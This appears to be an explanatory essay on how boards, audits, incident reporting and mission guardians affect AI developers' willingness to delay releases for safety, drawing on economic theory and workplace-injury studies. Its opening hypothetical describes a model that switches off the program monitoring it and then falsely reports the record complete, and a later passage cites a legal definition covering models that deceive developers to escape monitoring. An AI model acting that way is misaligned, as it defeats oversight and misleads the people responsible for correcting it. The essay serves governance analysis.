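# How boards, external audits and incident reporting affect whether AI developers can bear short-term safety costs

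## What a short-term safety cost is, and the four arrangements meant to help a company bear it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models before release and sometimes find a problem that takes time to fix. Suppose that in a final round of tests, a model works on a software task while a separate program records its actions. In a few runs, the model switches the recorder off and then reports that the record is complete. The engineers believe they can train this behaviour out, but retraining and retesting would take two months, and a rival is about to release a comparable model. The executives can delay the release, release the model on schedule and fix it later, or release it with the riskiest uses blocked.

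The delay would be a short-term safety cost, meaning money, time or market position that a company gives up now to lower the chance of later harm. Whether a company can bear such a cost depends partly on its finances and on how much competition it faces. It may also depend on who sits on the company's board, who checks its work from outside, what it must report to the authorities, and whether anyone besides investors has a say in its decisions. Bearing the cost includes being able to justify it afterwards to the people who paid for it.

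In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories said in public that the technology was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a company that pauses while the others carry on could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. That argument fits a long general pause better than the two-month repair, because fixing one model may prevent harm from that model whatever rivals do.

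### What the company gives up, and who gains

AI safety researchers often speak of an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the researchers' website Alignment Forum, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned (roughly, that it does what people intend) compared with building an unaligned one. The cost can be developers' time, extra computing power or weaker performance, as well as money. It can range from zero, when nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the point where aligning the system makes it useless. The essay *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* adds a time limit, defining the tax as any investment in alignment that a company expects to reduce its profits over the next 3 to 12 months. The limit is useful because it leaves open whether the investment pays off later.

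| What the company gives up | Who loses | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Time, by delaying a release | Investors, staff who own shares, customers waiting for the model | People the flaw would have harmed; rivals who release first |
| Sales, by withholding a model or refusing some customers | Investors and the customers it refuses | People those customers might have harmed; less careful sellers |
| Staff and computing power, by moving them to safety work | Product teams and the users of products that now arrive later | Users of the safer model; other developers, if the company publishes its methods |
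| Uses, by blocking certain requests | Legitimate users, such as a security researcher whose request the model refuses | People whom criminals would have targeted with the model's help |

Some of the benefit comes back to the company through fewer accidents and lawsuits and more trust from customers. A company might still refuse a safety cost for either of two reasons. It may be impatient, and reject a delay that would pay for itself in three years because it hurts this quarter's results. Or the delay may never pay for itself, because it protects people who have no dealings with the company. More patient investors would help with the first problem but do little about the second, so it matters which one an arrangement addresses.

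Delay can also be a mistake. The recorder problem might never have hurt anyone, and a two-month delay deprives people of a better model they would have used well. An arrangement deserves credit for helping a company delay when the danger warrants it, which is harder to measure than the number of delays. The Alignment Forum entry also credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between being willing to pay the tax and reducing it through better technical methods. Boards, audits and the other arrangements mainly affect a company's willingness to pay it.

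### Who decides inside a company

A company's board of directors is the body above its executives. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive and oversees long-term plans. Few boards would vote on every release, but a board could instruct the executives to hold back the model in the example.

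Boards often give detailed work to a committee of a few directors, such as one overseeing accounts or risk. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), a non-binding international standard that governments revised in 2023, treats committees as monitors and advisers, with the full board remaining responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise. The full board can therefore overrule a safety committee that recommends the two-month delay, unless the company's rules give the committee a power of its own.

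Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the company and those it is run for. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, care means making an informed decision, so a director voting on whether to release an AI model should read the test results that matter and question management's account of them. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, so a director may not push for release to profit personally from a rising share price. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, directors must balance stockholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose.

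The OECD advises governments to protect directors from lawsuits over diligent, good-faith decisions, even those with "clear short-term costs". This protection should apply only if the directors assessed whether they could reasonably expect the decision to contribute to the company's long-term success. A delay fits this condition more easily when it protects the company's own future than when it protects only outsiders.

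Many developers have also published a safety framework, which sets out how they will test their models and what they will do if a model reaches dangerous capabilities. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish one. It must describe the thresholds they use to recognise a dangerous capability, the protections they apply, and how they review those protections before deciding to deploy. A good framework settles part of the argument in advance. If it states that the company will not release a model that disables its own monitoring, the engineers who want two more months need only show that the test result is real.

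### Audits and evaluations, incidents and near misses

People in the field use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, but the two can do different things. An evaluation measures something about a model or the organisation that builds it. The test with the recorder is an evaluation of a model. An audit is a systematic check by a qualified party of whether a company's claims are accurate or its practices meet a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this distinction and adds a third term, verification, for confirming that one specific claim is true. An auditor in the example might ask whether the developer ran all the tests that its framework promised, whether the executives saw the bad result, and whether they did what the framework required. An external audit is one that an outside party performs. Some outside assessors are embedded evaluators,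 who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

An incident, in the everyday sense, is something that went wrong. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both and distinguishes them from hazards, the underlying conditions that make incidents possible. By this definition, the misbehaviour in the test reveals a hazard. If the company releases the model and a customer's copy switches off a recorder at a hospital, but a technician notices in time, that is a near miss.

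Legal definitions are narrower and do not agree. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare them in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and find that the European Union's AI Act ties a "serious incident" to harm that has happened. California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which New York has adopted, covers four types, three of which involve actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if no one is injured. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so the developer in the example would have nothing to report if its engineers built their test to catch this kind of deception.

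### The four arrangements and the claims for them

Independent boards are the arrangement closest to the decision. An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material business tie to the company. Startups tend to fill their boards with directors who are not independent. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, insist on board seats to protect their money and use them to influence budgets and the hiring and firing of senior managers. A director who represents these investors stands to lose from a two-month delay. The claim to be tested is that independent directors, with less to lose, will back a warranted delay that executives and investors would reject. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues more generally that separating the people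 who assess risk from those who decide can keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Fan and Nguyen propose that the law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee.

Independence removes one reason for a director to favour release, but it does not give the director a reason to protect people outside the company, and the stockholders who elect independent directors can usually replace one whose votes they dislike. A mission guardian might address both problems. This is a body with no ordinary profit stake, such as a trust or nonprofit, that can appoint directors or block decisions to protect a company's stated purpose. Anthropic has a trust of this kind and OpenAI a nonprofit. The idea is that directors will accept a costly delay more readily when people who do not profit from the release have the power to remove them or to overrule the executives.

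External audits could help by informing the board and by recovering some of the money a delay costs. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. An auditor outside that chain of command could tell the board that releasing the model would break the company's own framework. Audits could also help customers distinguish the careful developer, which pays for its two months of repairs, from a careless one that makes the same safety claims but spends less. If auditors checked those claims, customers and insurers could favour the careful company, which could then earn back part of the cost of the delay. But audits cost money too, and where they are voluntary, the companies that volunteer bear that expense. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot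 stop anything, so an audit changes the decision only if somebody with authority acts on it.

Incident reporting affects the release decision less directly, since most reports come after a release. Executives who know that they will have to report a serious failure may find the early release less attractive. Reports from other companies could also help the engineers argue their case. If three developers had already described near misses with models that disabled monitoring, the test result would be harder to dismiss. The first effect depends on accountability and the second on learning, and Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems in other industries serve both, because the fear of a fine discourages people from volunteering what they know. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that when reports stay with the developers, outsiders cannot study the causes or hold anyone to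 account, and developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

Stakeholder representation means a formal say in company decisions for people other than investors, such as workers or the public. It could mean board seats for elected employees or for people who represent users and bystanders. Its supporters expect that people who would suffer from a bad release will give the danger more weight, and that employees will bring knowledge that executives might otherwise filter out. An engineer who watched the recorder go off could tell a colleague on the board. The OECD standard calls for employee directors to have training, access to information and independence from the chief executive. It also holds them to the same duty as every other director, to act in the best interest of the company. They can therefore bring a different view of the facts, but they have no mandate to vote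 for the workforce. Workers and the public also don't always want the same thing. Staff who own shares lose from a delay just as investors do, so evidence about worker directors may not apply to public ones.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Economic theory can identify when a company would refuse a worthwhile safety cost and which arrangement would lead it to accept the cost, but not how large the effect is in practice. To estimate that, researchers compare many companies statistically, mostly in industries with long records of injuries, pollution or spending. But careful companies may choose different owners and boards in the first place, so researchers can mistake the results of that care for an effect of the owners or boards. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning an arrangement at random. They provide the strongest evidence of cause, but only for the factories or auditors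 that took part.

Reports on accidents in aviation, nuclear power, oil and banking can trace a single warning through an organisation to the point where it stopped. But investigators write them because something went badly wrong, so the reports give little idea of how often the same arrangement worked. Statutes and company charters set out what directors may and must do, but they do not show how directors will act when a rival is three weeks ahead.

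The most direct evidence comes from the record of AI developers, which is short. Few companies are involved, since SB 53 places its fullest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rules are also new. SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the first American law on frontier AI safety, took effect only on 1 January 2026. The industry has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law. Successes may be the hardest to find, because a developer that quietly takes two months to repair an unannounced model has no reason to disclose the delay.

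## Economic theory of why companies spend too little on safety

Economists have several explanations for why a company would refuse a safety cost that is worth paying. Invented figures for the two-month delay make them easier to compare. Suppose the delay costs the developer $600 million in lost sales. The repair lowers the model's chance of causing an accident from 2% to 1%, and the accident would do $100 billion of harm. On average the repair prevents $1 billion of harm (1% of $100 billion), so it is worth $400 million more than it costs.

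### Harm that falls on other people

The developer would not save that whole $1 billion. Most of the victims would be outsiders, and some would never sue or could not prove which company's model had hurt them. If the company expects to bear 20% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the delay is worth $200 million to it. The delay would cost $600 million, so a board that looks only at profit would release the model, even though delaying would prevent $1 billion of harm.

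Economists call the other 80% an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. The profit-minded board rejects the delay because the company bears too little of the harm, not because the board is impatient, so it would vote differently only if the company's share rose above the break-even point of 60%. If reporting duties revealed accidents and courts made the company compensate more of the victims, its share might rise to 70%. The delay would then be worth $700 million to the company, and even the profit-minded board would choose it. A rise from 20% to 50% would cost the company another $30 billion after an accident but would not change the board's decision.

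The economist Milton Friedman defended the traditional view that companies should pursue profit and leave the harms they cause to governments. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) describes Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's reply, which is that regulators cannot make companies bear every cost they cause and that preventing harm is often cheaper than undoing it. Not burning coal, for example, costs less than removing the pollution from the air afterwards. Similarly, an AI developer can retrain its model before release far more easily than anyone can repair the damage later.

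### Hidden spending and the share price

A company may turn down the delay even when it bears 70% of the harm and would profit from waiting. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows how this can happen when investors are rational and managers understand their own business. Investors cannot observe a company's long-run prospects, so they use current earnings to forecast later ones. Managers care about today's share price, perhaps because they plan to sell shares, fear a takeover or need to issue new stock. They can raise this year's earnings by cutting spending that would have increased later earnings, and investors cannot see the cuts.

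The investors are not fooled. They expect managers to inflate earnings and mark the figures down accordingly. But a manager who stopped would suffer for it, because investors would go on marking down earnings that were now honest. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In his model, managers pull earnings forward until

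c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here b is the amount managers pull forward, and c′(b) is what the last dollar pulled forward costs the company next year. r is the return investors require, and π is the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell at today's price. α measures how much an extra dollar of current earnings raises investors' forecast of later earnings. If π is zero, managers reject only investments that return less than r. As π rises, they also reject investments with higher and higher returns.

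If investors require a 10% return and raise their forecast by 20 cents for every extra dollar earned now, managers who expect to sell 5% of their shares will refuse any hidden investment that returns less than about 27%. The delay costs $600 million and saves the company an expected $700 million, a return of 17% if the saving comes a year later. That is more than investors require but too little for the managers. If investors ignored current earnings altogether, the managers would require only about 16%, and the delay's return would be just high enough.

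Stein therefore expects start-ups to suffer less than mature companies, since their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. AI developers may not have that protection for long. Aghion and Stein (2008) extend the idea to a stock market that sometimes rewards growth and sometimes profit margins, where companies pursue whichever investors currently favour. A developer that nobody yet expects to be profitable can still be under pressure to increase sales, which a delay directly reduces. Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reports that its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. That should protect against a hostile takeover, but the company may still want to sell new stock, and its staff may want to sell theirs. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's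 IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

The mechanism applies only to spending that investors cannot see. Stein notes that a new factory is easy to identify, so managers gain little by cancelling one. Staff time spent looking for flaws in a model is much easier to cut unnoticed, because it is recorded with other operating expenses. A delayed release is an intermediate case, because investors can see the delay but may not know whether the company is being careful or has run into technical trouble. An external audit could help by confirming the reason.

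The economist Michael Jensen argued that stock market pressure mainly stops managers from wasting investors' money. Stein does not deny that it can, but objects that when investors cannot see what managers know, this pressure will also lead managers to forgo some worthwhile projects.

### Work that is hard to measure

Even if the company as a whole would gain from the delay, the people who make the decision might not. If the head of product receives a bonus of 0.1% of annual sales, the delay costs that person $600,000. The accident that the delay might prevent would not change the bonus, and there is at least a 98% chance that no accident would have happened without the delay.

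*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from an employee but can measure some of them better than others. The employee has limited attention, so a larger reward for one task draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity or writing. Factory workers who earn a fixed amount per item may produce more while letting the machines deteriorate. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the employer should make the bonus for any task that competes with it. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when the employer could measure part of the work accurately, provided employees do some careful work without a bonus.

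Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that the employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, or restrict the competing activity. A developer could therefore pay its safety staff a salary with no link to sales, and forbid any release until they finish their tests. Separating the jobs removes the conflict within one person's pay, but the two teams still have conflicting goals. The product team can tell the chief executive exactly what a two-month delay will cost, while the safety team has only an estimate of an accident that will probably never happen.

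Audits could make careful work easier to measure and so easier to reward. But people who are rewarded for a measured result may neglect the work it is meant to reflect. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Similarly, if an auditor counts completed safety tests, a developer's staff may complete more of them and spend less time on dangers that no test covers.

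### When a rival gains from the delay

Suppose a rival releases its own model during the two-month delay and takes $600 million of the company's business. This raises the cost of the delay from $600 million to $1.2 billion, which is more than the harm prevented even if the board counts all of it, so both boards release the model. For society, the second $600 million has only moved from one company to another, but directors are responsible for their own company. The delay may also prevent less harm if customers move to a rival model with the same flaw.

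If the rival faces the same choice, the two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the outcome for a company whose board counts all the harm from its own model, in millions of dollars relative to the outcome if both companies release.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | +400 | −200 |
| Company releases | +600 | 0 |

The company is $200 million better off releasing, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both delayed. For both to delay, each has to make its pause conditional, waiting only as long as an auditor can confirm that the other is waiting too. A promise from the rival is not enough, and neither is proof that the rival has paused, because the company could then release and take the rival's customers.

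The auditor must also detect violations quickly. If customers would switch at an even rate over eight weeks, a company caught one week after breaking the pause would gain $75 million and lose the $400 million that the joint pause was worth to it. The joint pause is worth only $100 million to a profit-minded board whose company bears 70% of the harm, so that company would profit from breaking the pause if it went undetected for two weeks, though not if it was caught after one.

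Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study a harsher race, in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind a rival winning safely, to 1, where it minds this as much as a disaster.

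When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each of the n teams chooses

s = μ / (en)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, both choose full safety and the danger disappears. A low μ means that cutting corners matters more than skill, which makes every version of the race more dangerous.

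More surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the two teams in the first example learn each other's capabilities, because the leader then takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. This complicates the case for audits, since an auditor who revealed how close each developer was to a breakthrough could speed up the race. An auditor could avoid this by confirming that a company had paused without disclosing what its models can do. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest agreements that would let teams move away from the dangerous equilibrium.

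In the model, developers race only once and only one can win. Real developers release many AI models and share a market, so they lose less by coming second and have less reason to abandon safety altogether. If one developer breaks an agreement, the others can also punish it at the next release.

### Handing the decision to someone else

A mission guardian, such as a trust that can appoint directors, resembles a solution that economists proposed for inflation. A government wants people to expect low inflation, but once workers and employers have agreed on wages, it is tempted to let prices rise faster to create jobs. People anticipate this and ask for higher wages, so inflation rises but no jobs are created. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) shows that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than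 society does. People know that this banker will resist the temptation, so they expect lower inflation.

An AI developer can have the same difficulty when it promises to be careful. Suppose that a delay would cost it $600 million and prevent $1 billion of harm, of which it would bear 20%, and that customers would pay $500 million more if they trusted it to delay when necessary. The extra revenue and the $200 million saved on accidents would more than cover the delay. But customers sign their contracts before any problem appears. When one does, the company already has their money, and delaying would cost $600 million to save $200 million, so the board would release the model. Customers can predict this, so they don't pay extra. If a guardian that counts all the harm has the final say, customers can expect the delay and will pay. The company ends up $100 million better off because it gave up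 the decision.

That result depends on someone rewarding the promise. Without the customers' $500 million, the guardian's delay protects outsiders but costs shareholders $400 million, which gives them a strong reason to want the guardian removed. Rogoff also finds that the ideal central banker puts a large but limited weight on inflation, because one who cared about nothing else would respond badly to large economic shocks. Likewise, a guardian that cared only about preventing accidents would hold back models whose benefits far outweigh their dangers.

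The weakness of this arrangement is that whoever granted the power can usually take it back. In a later conference paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff considers the objection that an independent central bank is a "mere veil" and that the government will overrule it as soon as the two seriously disagree. He takes this seriously but argues that delegation can help even when it is revocable, as long as revoking it takes time. By this reasoning, a guardian that investors need six months to remove can protect a two-month delay, though they may remove it before it can protect a second one.

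The independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept their power over its parent company, Unilever, until they used it in a way that cost Unilever a great deal. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes an analysis of the case by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. Any disputes stayed private for two decades. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee, which led to boycotts and lawsuits against Unilever. The next year Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. It later spun off its ice cream business.

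According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow over time. This provision makes the company easier to invest in. Fried regards the investors' power as a strength, because trustees who fear removal will back off before they do serious damage to the company. But trustees who back off under pressure cannot assure anyone that the company will go through with a delay that its investors oppose.

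### Whether profit wears down the mission

Roberto Tallarita, another Harvard law professor, argues that profit can defeat a mission structure without anyone formally changing the rules. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew his lessons from OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. As Matteo Gatti explains in a 2024 review for Jotwell, a website on legal scholarship, OpenAI's investors had no formal say in the decision, but Microsoft could offer jobs to Altman and his team, who were free to work elsewhere. Tallarita likens this to buying the company without paying its shareholders.

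He thinks better drafting would not solve this. A company whose profit limits had no loopholes would struggle to raise money against competitors with looser limits, so it might stay true to its mission but fall behind. He also doubts that legal control over a company would be much use if its AI could not be controlled. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes his conclusion that innovations in governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He still wants companies to experiment with governance, and thinks combining safety with the profit motive is more promising than trying to suppress that motive.

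Hart and Zingales describe another route to the same outcome, which they call "amoral drift". At a 20% share of the harm, the delay makes the company worth $400 million less to its owners, so a bidder who promises to release the model can offer shareholders up to $400 million more. Someone who owns a millionth of the shares would gain up to $400 and knows that one small sale will hardly affect the result, so even shareholders who would prefer the company to delay may sell. Directors who want to keep control can anticipate such a bid and release the model themselves.

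Founders who hold most of the votes can block such a bid. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI developers have guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders while giving large stakes in future profits to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These groups can pressure a developer without a vote by threatening to leave or to withhold what it needs.

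The counterargument is that safety is also profitable. It helps companies avoid accidents and keep customers' trust, and a model that reliably follows instructions is a better product. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, adds that a stated public mission reassures regulators and talented potential hires. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively.

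Both sides can be right, depending on the amounts. At a 20% share of the harm, trust and easier hiring would have to bring in another $400 million before the delay paid for itself. If they bring in less, the pressure Tallarita describes remains. It also follows that a developer's conduct reveals little about its mission when the careful choice is also the profitable one. Variant makes this point about Anthropic's call for an industry-wide slowdown, which would also have kept Anthropic's competitors behind it. Conduct is more informative when the company stood to lose money by being careful.

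### Assumptions and testable predictions

These calculations assume that the board knows the odds of an accident, but in practice the directors would argue about them. If they believed that the repair would cut the chance of an accident only from 2% to 1.5%, the expected benefit would be $500 million, and even a board that counted every dollar of harm would still release the model. Changing whom the directors care about would not settle a disagreement over the danger. Audits and reports of near misses might settle it by giving the directors better evidence.

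In principle, researchers can test the externality argument fairly easily by comparing similar companies before and after a change in liability or reporting law. They should expect an uneven response, because making companies bear more of the harm they cause changes only those decisions that were already close to break-even.

Stein's theory is harder to test. Jensen pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, and took this as evidence that investors do not punish long-term thinking. Stein answers that managers who reject all but the best projects would also announce mostly good ones, so the rise fits both theories. Company accounts are of limited help because they do not separately show the spending that managers are most likely to cut. A better test would be whether results that managers cannot easily hide, such as injuries, worsen when executives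 are about to sell shares or are close to missing an earnings forecast.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is well suited to experiments, because an employer can change a bonus or an inspection for some workers and not others, then measure the effect on the tasks it does not reward. They cite some non-experimental evidence that electronics companies tend to employ their own sales staff when performance is hard to measure, and that franchise owners face much stronger financial incentives than the managers of identical company-owned shops. This suggests that companies set pay roughly as the theory predicts, but not that doing so prevents accidents.

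There are too few cases to test the racing and delegation models statistically. Gioino reports that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever had mission guardians able to override investors. A test of the racing model would compare how long developers spend on safety testing with how close their nearest rival is, but developers rarely publish enough about either.

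## Statistical studies of financial pressure, ownership and worker representation

Few companies track what they spend on safety, so researchers study injuries, deaths and the violations that inspectors find. In the United States, employers covered by federal safety law must log every injury that needs more than first aid, and a government survey collects logs from hundreds of thousands of workplaces each year. Economists match these records to the parent companies' debts, owners and earnings to test whether injuries are more common when money is short or investors are impatient. They cannot assign debts or owners at random, so the reliability of each result depends on how sound its comparison is.

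### Companies that barely meet a forecast

Investors can react sharply when a company's earnings fall slightly short of stock market analysts' forecasts. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent. Companies that meet or just beat the forecast have often strained to do so, which makes them a good group for testing Stein's theory that managers under pressure cut spending that investors cannot see.

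*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample had 35,350 yearly records of individual workplaces, belonging to 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), which reprints an article by Caskey and Ozel. OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that between 2002 and 2011, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat the forecast, against one in 27 at the others. The gap was between 5% and 15% after adjusting for other differences.

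Injuries were most common at companies that met their forecasts or beat them narrowly, where managers had the most reason to cut spending or push workers harder. If the cause were bad management, which leads to both accidents and low profits, injuries should have been most common at companies that missed their forecasts. If busy years caused both injuries and high profits, injuries should have been most common at companies that beat their forecasts easily. The extra injuries coincided with cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and with higher output per worker. Either way, the company was refusing to give up money or time for safety in the short term.

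The gap was smaller in states where injuries added more to an employer's compensation costs, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. This fits the externality argument, since companies that bore more of the harm gave in less to the pressure. The gap was also smaller in heavily unionised industries. The comparison cannot rule out that managers who chase every target also run harsher workplaces for other reasons.

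Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where the company's internal governance is weak or few workers in the industry belong to unions. Managers also discussed safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts were present. Analysts choose which companies to follow and may prefer well-run ones, so this result is no more secure than Caskey and Ozel's. The two results are compatible if managers cut corners to meet analysts' forecasts, but analysts also notice when a company is careless. In that case, it would matter what outsiders can see about an AI developer besides its revenue.

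### Companies short of money

A company may also skimp on safety because it lacks the money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, examined 43,721 yearly workplace records from 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between workplaces, such as dangerous machinery, and they allowed for trends in each industry and state. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, the injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year, or about two more injuries for every thousand employees. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%.

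Injuries rose after debt did, and a company's injuries had no relation to its later debt, so the injuries probably did not cause the borrowing. But cash holdings and cash flow, which ought to matter for the same reason as debt, had no detectable relation to injuries in this test. Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating the debt result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

They therefore looked for events that gave some companies money, or took it away, for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 the United States briefly let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which left companies with such profits more cash. When credit markets froze in 2007, companies whose loans happened to be falling due had to find cash to repay them, while others did not. When oil rose from about $25 to over $130 a barrel, oil producers had more to spend on the other businesses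 they owned. Across these events, a typical-sized increase in cash flow (one standard deviation) reduced injuries by roughly 8% to 12%.

The oil test covers only 19 exposed companies, and in all three events the exposed companies differed from the rest before the researchers matched them with similar ones. But mostly different companies gained or lost in each event, so a hidden difference would have to produce the same pattern three times by coincidence. Cohn and Wardlaw also had to explain an earlier result by Filer and Golbe, who found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. They point out that the earlier study had a small sample and did not compare each workplace with itself over time, and that a company short of cash can cut spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

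When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety for rank-and-file employees then gets worse, and attributes this to lenders pressing for lower costs. But such companies are usually in trouble already, so the lenders' own effect is hard to isolate.

This kind of pressure applies whatever directors care about. Every member of a developer's board might favour the two-month delay and still reject it, because losing $600 million of sales would leave the company unable to pay for its computing power. To prevent this, independent directors would have to act much earlier, by stopping the company from borrowing so much, or committing to so much spending, that it could not afford to wait.

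### Owners who can wait, and owners who cannot see

In a private-equity buyout, an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell it at a profit some years later. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after buyouts, although debt alone would be expected to raise them. The study covered buyouts of publicly traded American companies between 1997 and 2007 and matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after, injuries fell by between 11% and 15% relative to the matched workplaces, or by three or four a year at an average workplace of 448 employees.

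Injury rates had moved in parallel before the buyouts, and the fall began only in the second year, about when new working practices should start to have an effect. Government inspectors also found fewer violations, which suggests that the new owners weren't simply hiding injuries. Companies with a larger fall in injuries were also more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable outcome for the new owners, so the owners apparently gained from the improvement.

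One explanation is that buyouts freed managers from stock-market pressure. Injuries fell most at companies with many analysts following them, shareholders who traded frequently, and signs that their accounts had been made to look better. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues reported that injuries did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private, and they linked this result to relief from short-term market pressure. In the 2020 version, they call conclusions about short-termism speculative because these companies may have differed in other ways. Private-equity firms also choose their targets and may pick companies whose operations they know how to improve. Executives told the researchers about closer monitoring and a return to the company's core business, either of which could reduce injuries regardless of stock-market pressure.

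Gilje and Wittry's *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (2021) studied the opposite change, in an industry with better records of rare dangers. It followed 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed from private owners to companies listed on the stock market. Federal inspectors classify each violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. When a mine passed to a listed company, violations unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, but the researchers found no sign of recklessness about the most probable dangers. Deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average. The mines also produced 13% more coal per hour of work, which would add about $3.2 million a year to an average mine's profit if wages stayed the same.

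Of these studies, this one is the closest to the decision facing an AI developer. When a company accepts more low-probability dangers, the only visible result is usually higher output, so shareholders think it is well managed until somebody dies. The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling, which supports this interpretation. In those years, shareholders could not easily tell whether poor results were due to the market or the managers, and managers had the most reason to prove themselves.

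The private owners may also have cared about more than money. The difference between private and listed mines appeared only near company headquarters, where private owners were likely to live among the miners. When inspectors' offices moved farther away, listed companies committed more violations, but privately owned ones did not. Both patterns fit Hart and Zingales's concern that selling a company to dispersed shareholders removes the people who felt responsible for the harm it causes.

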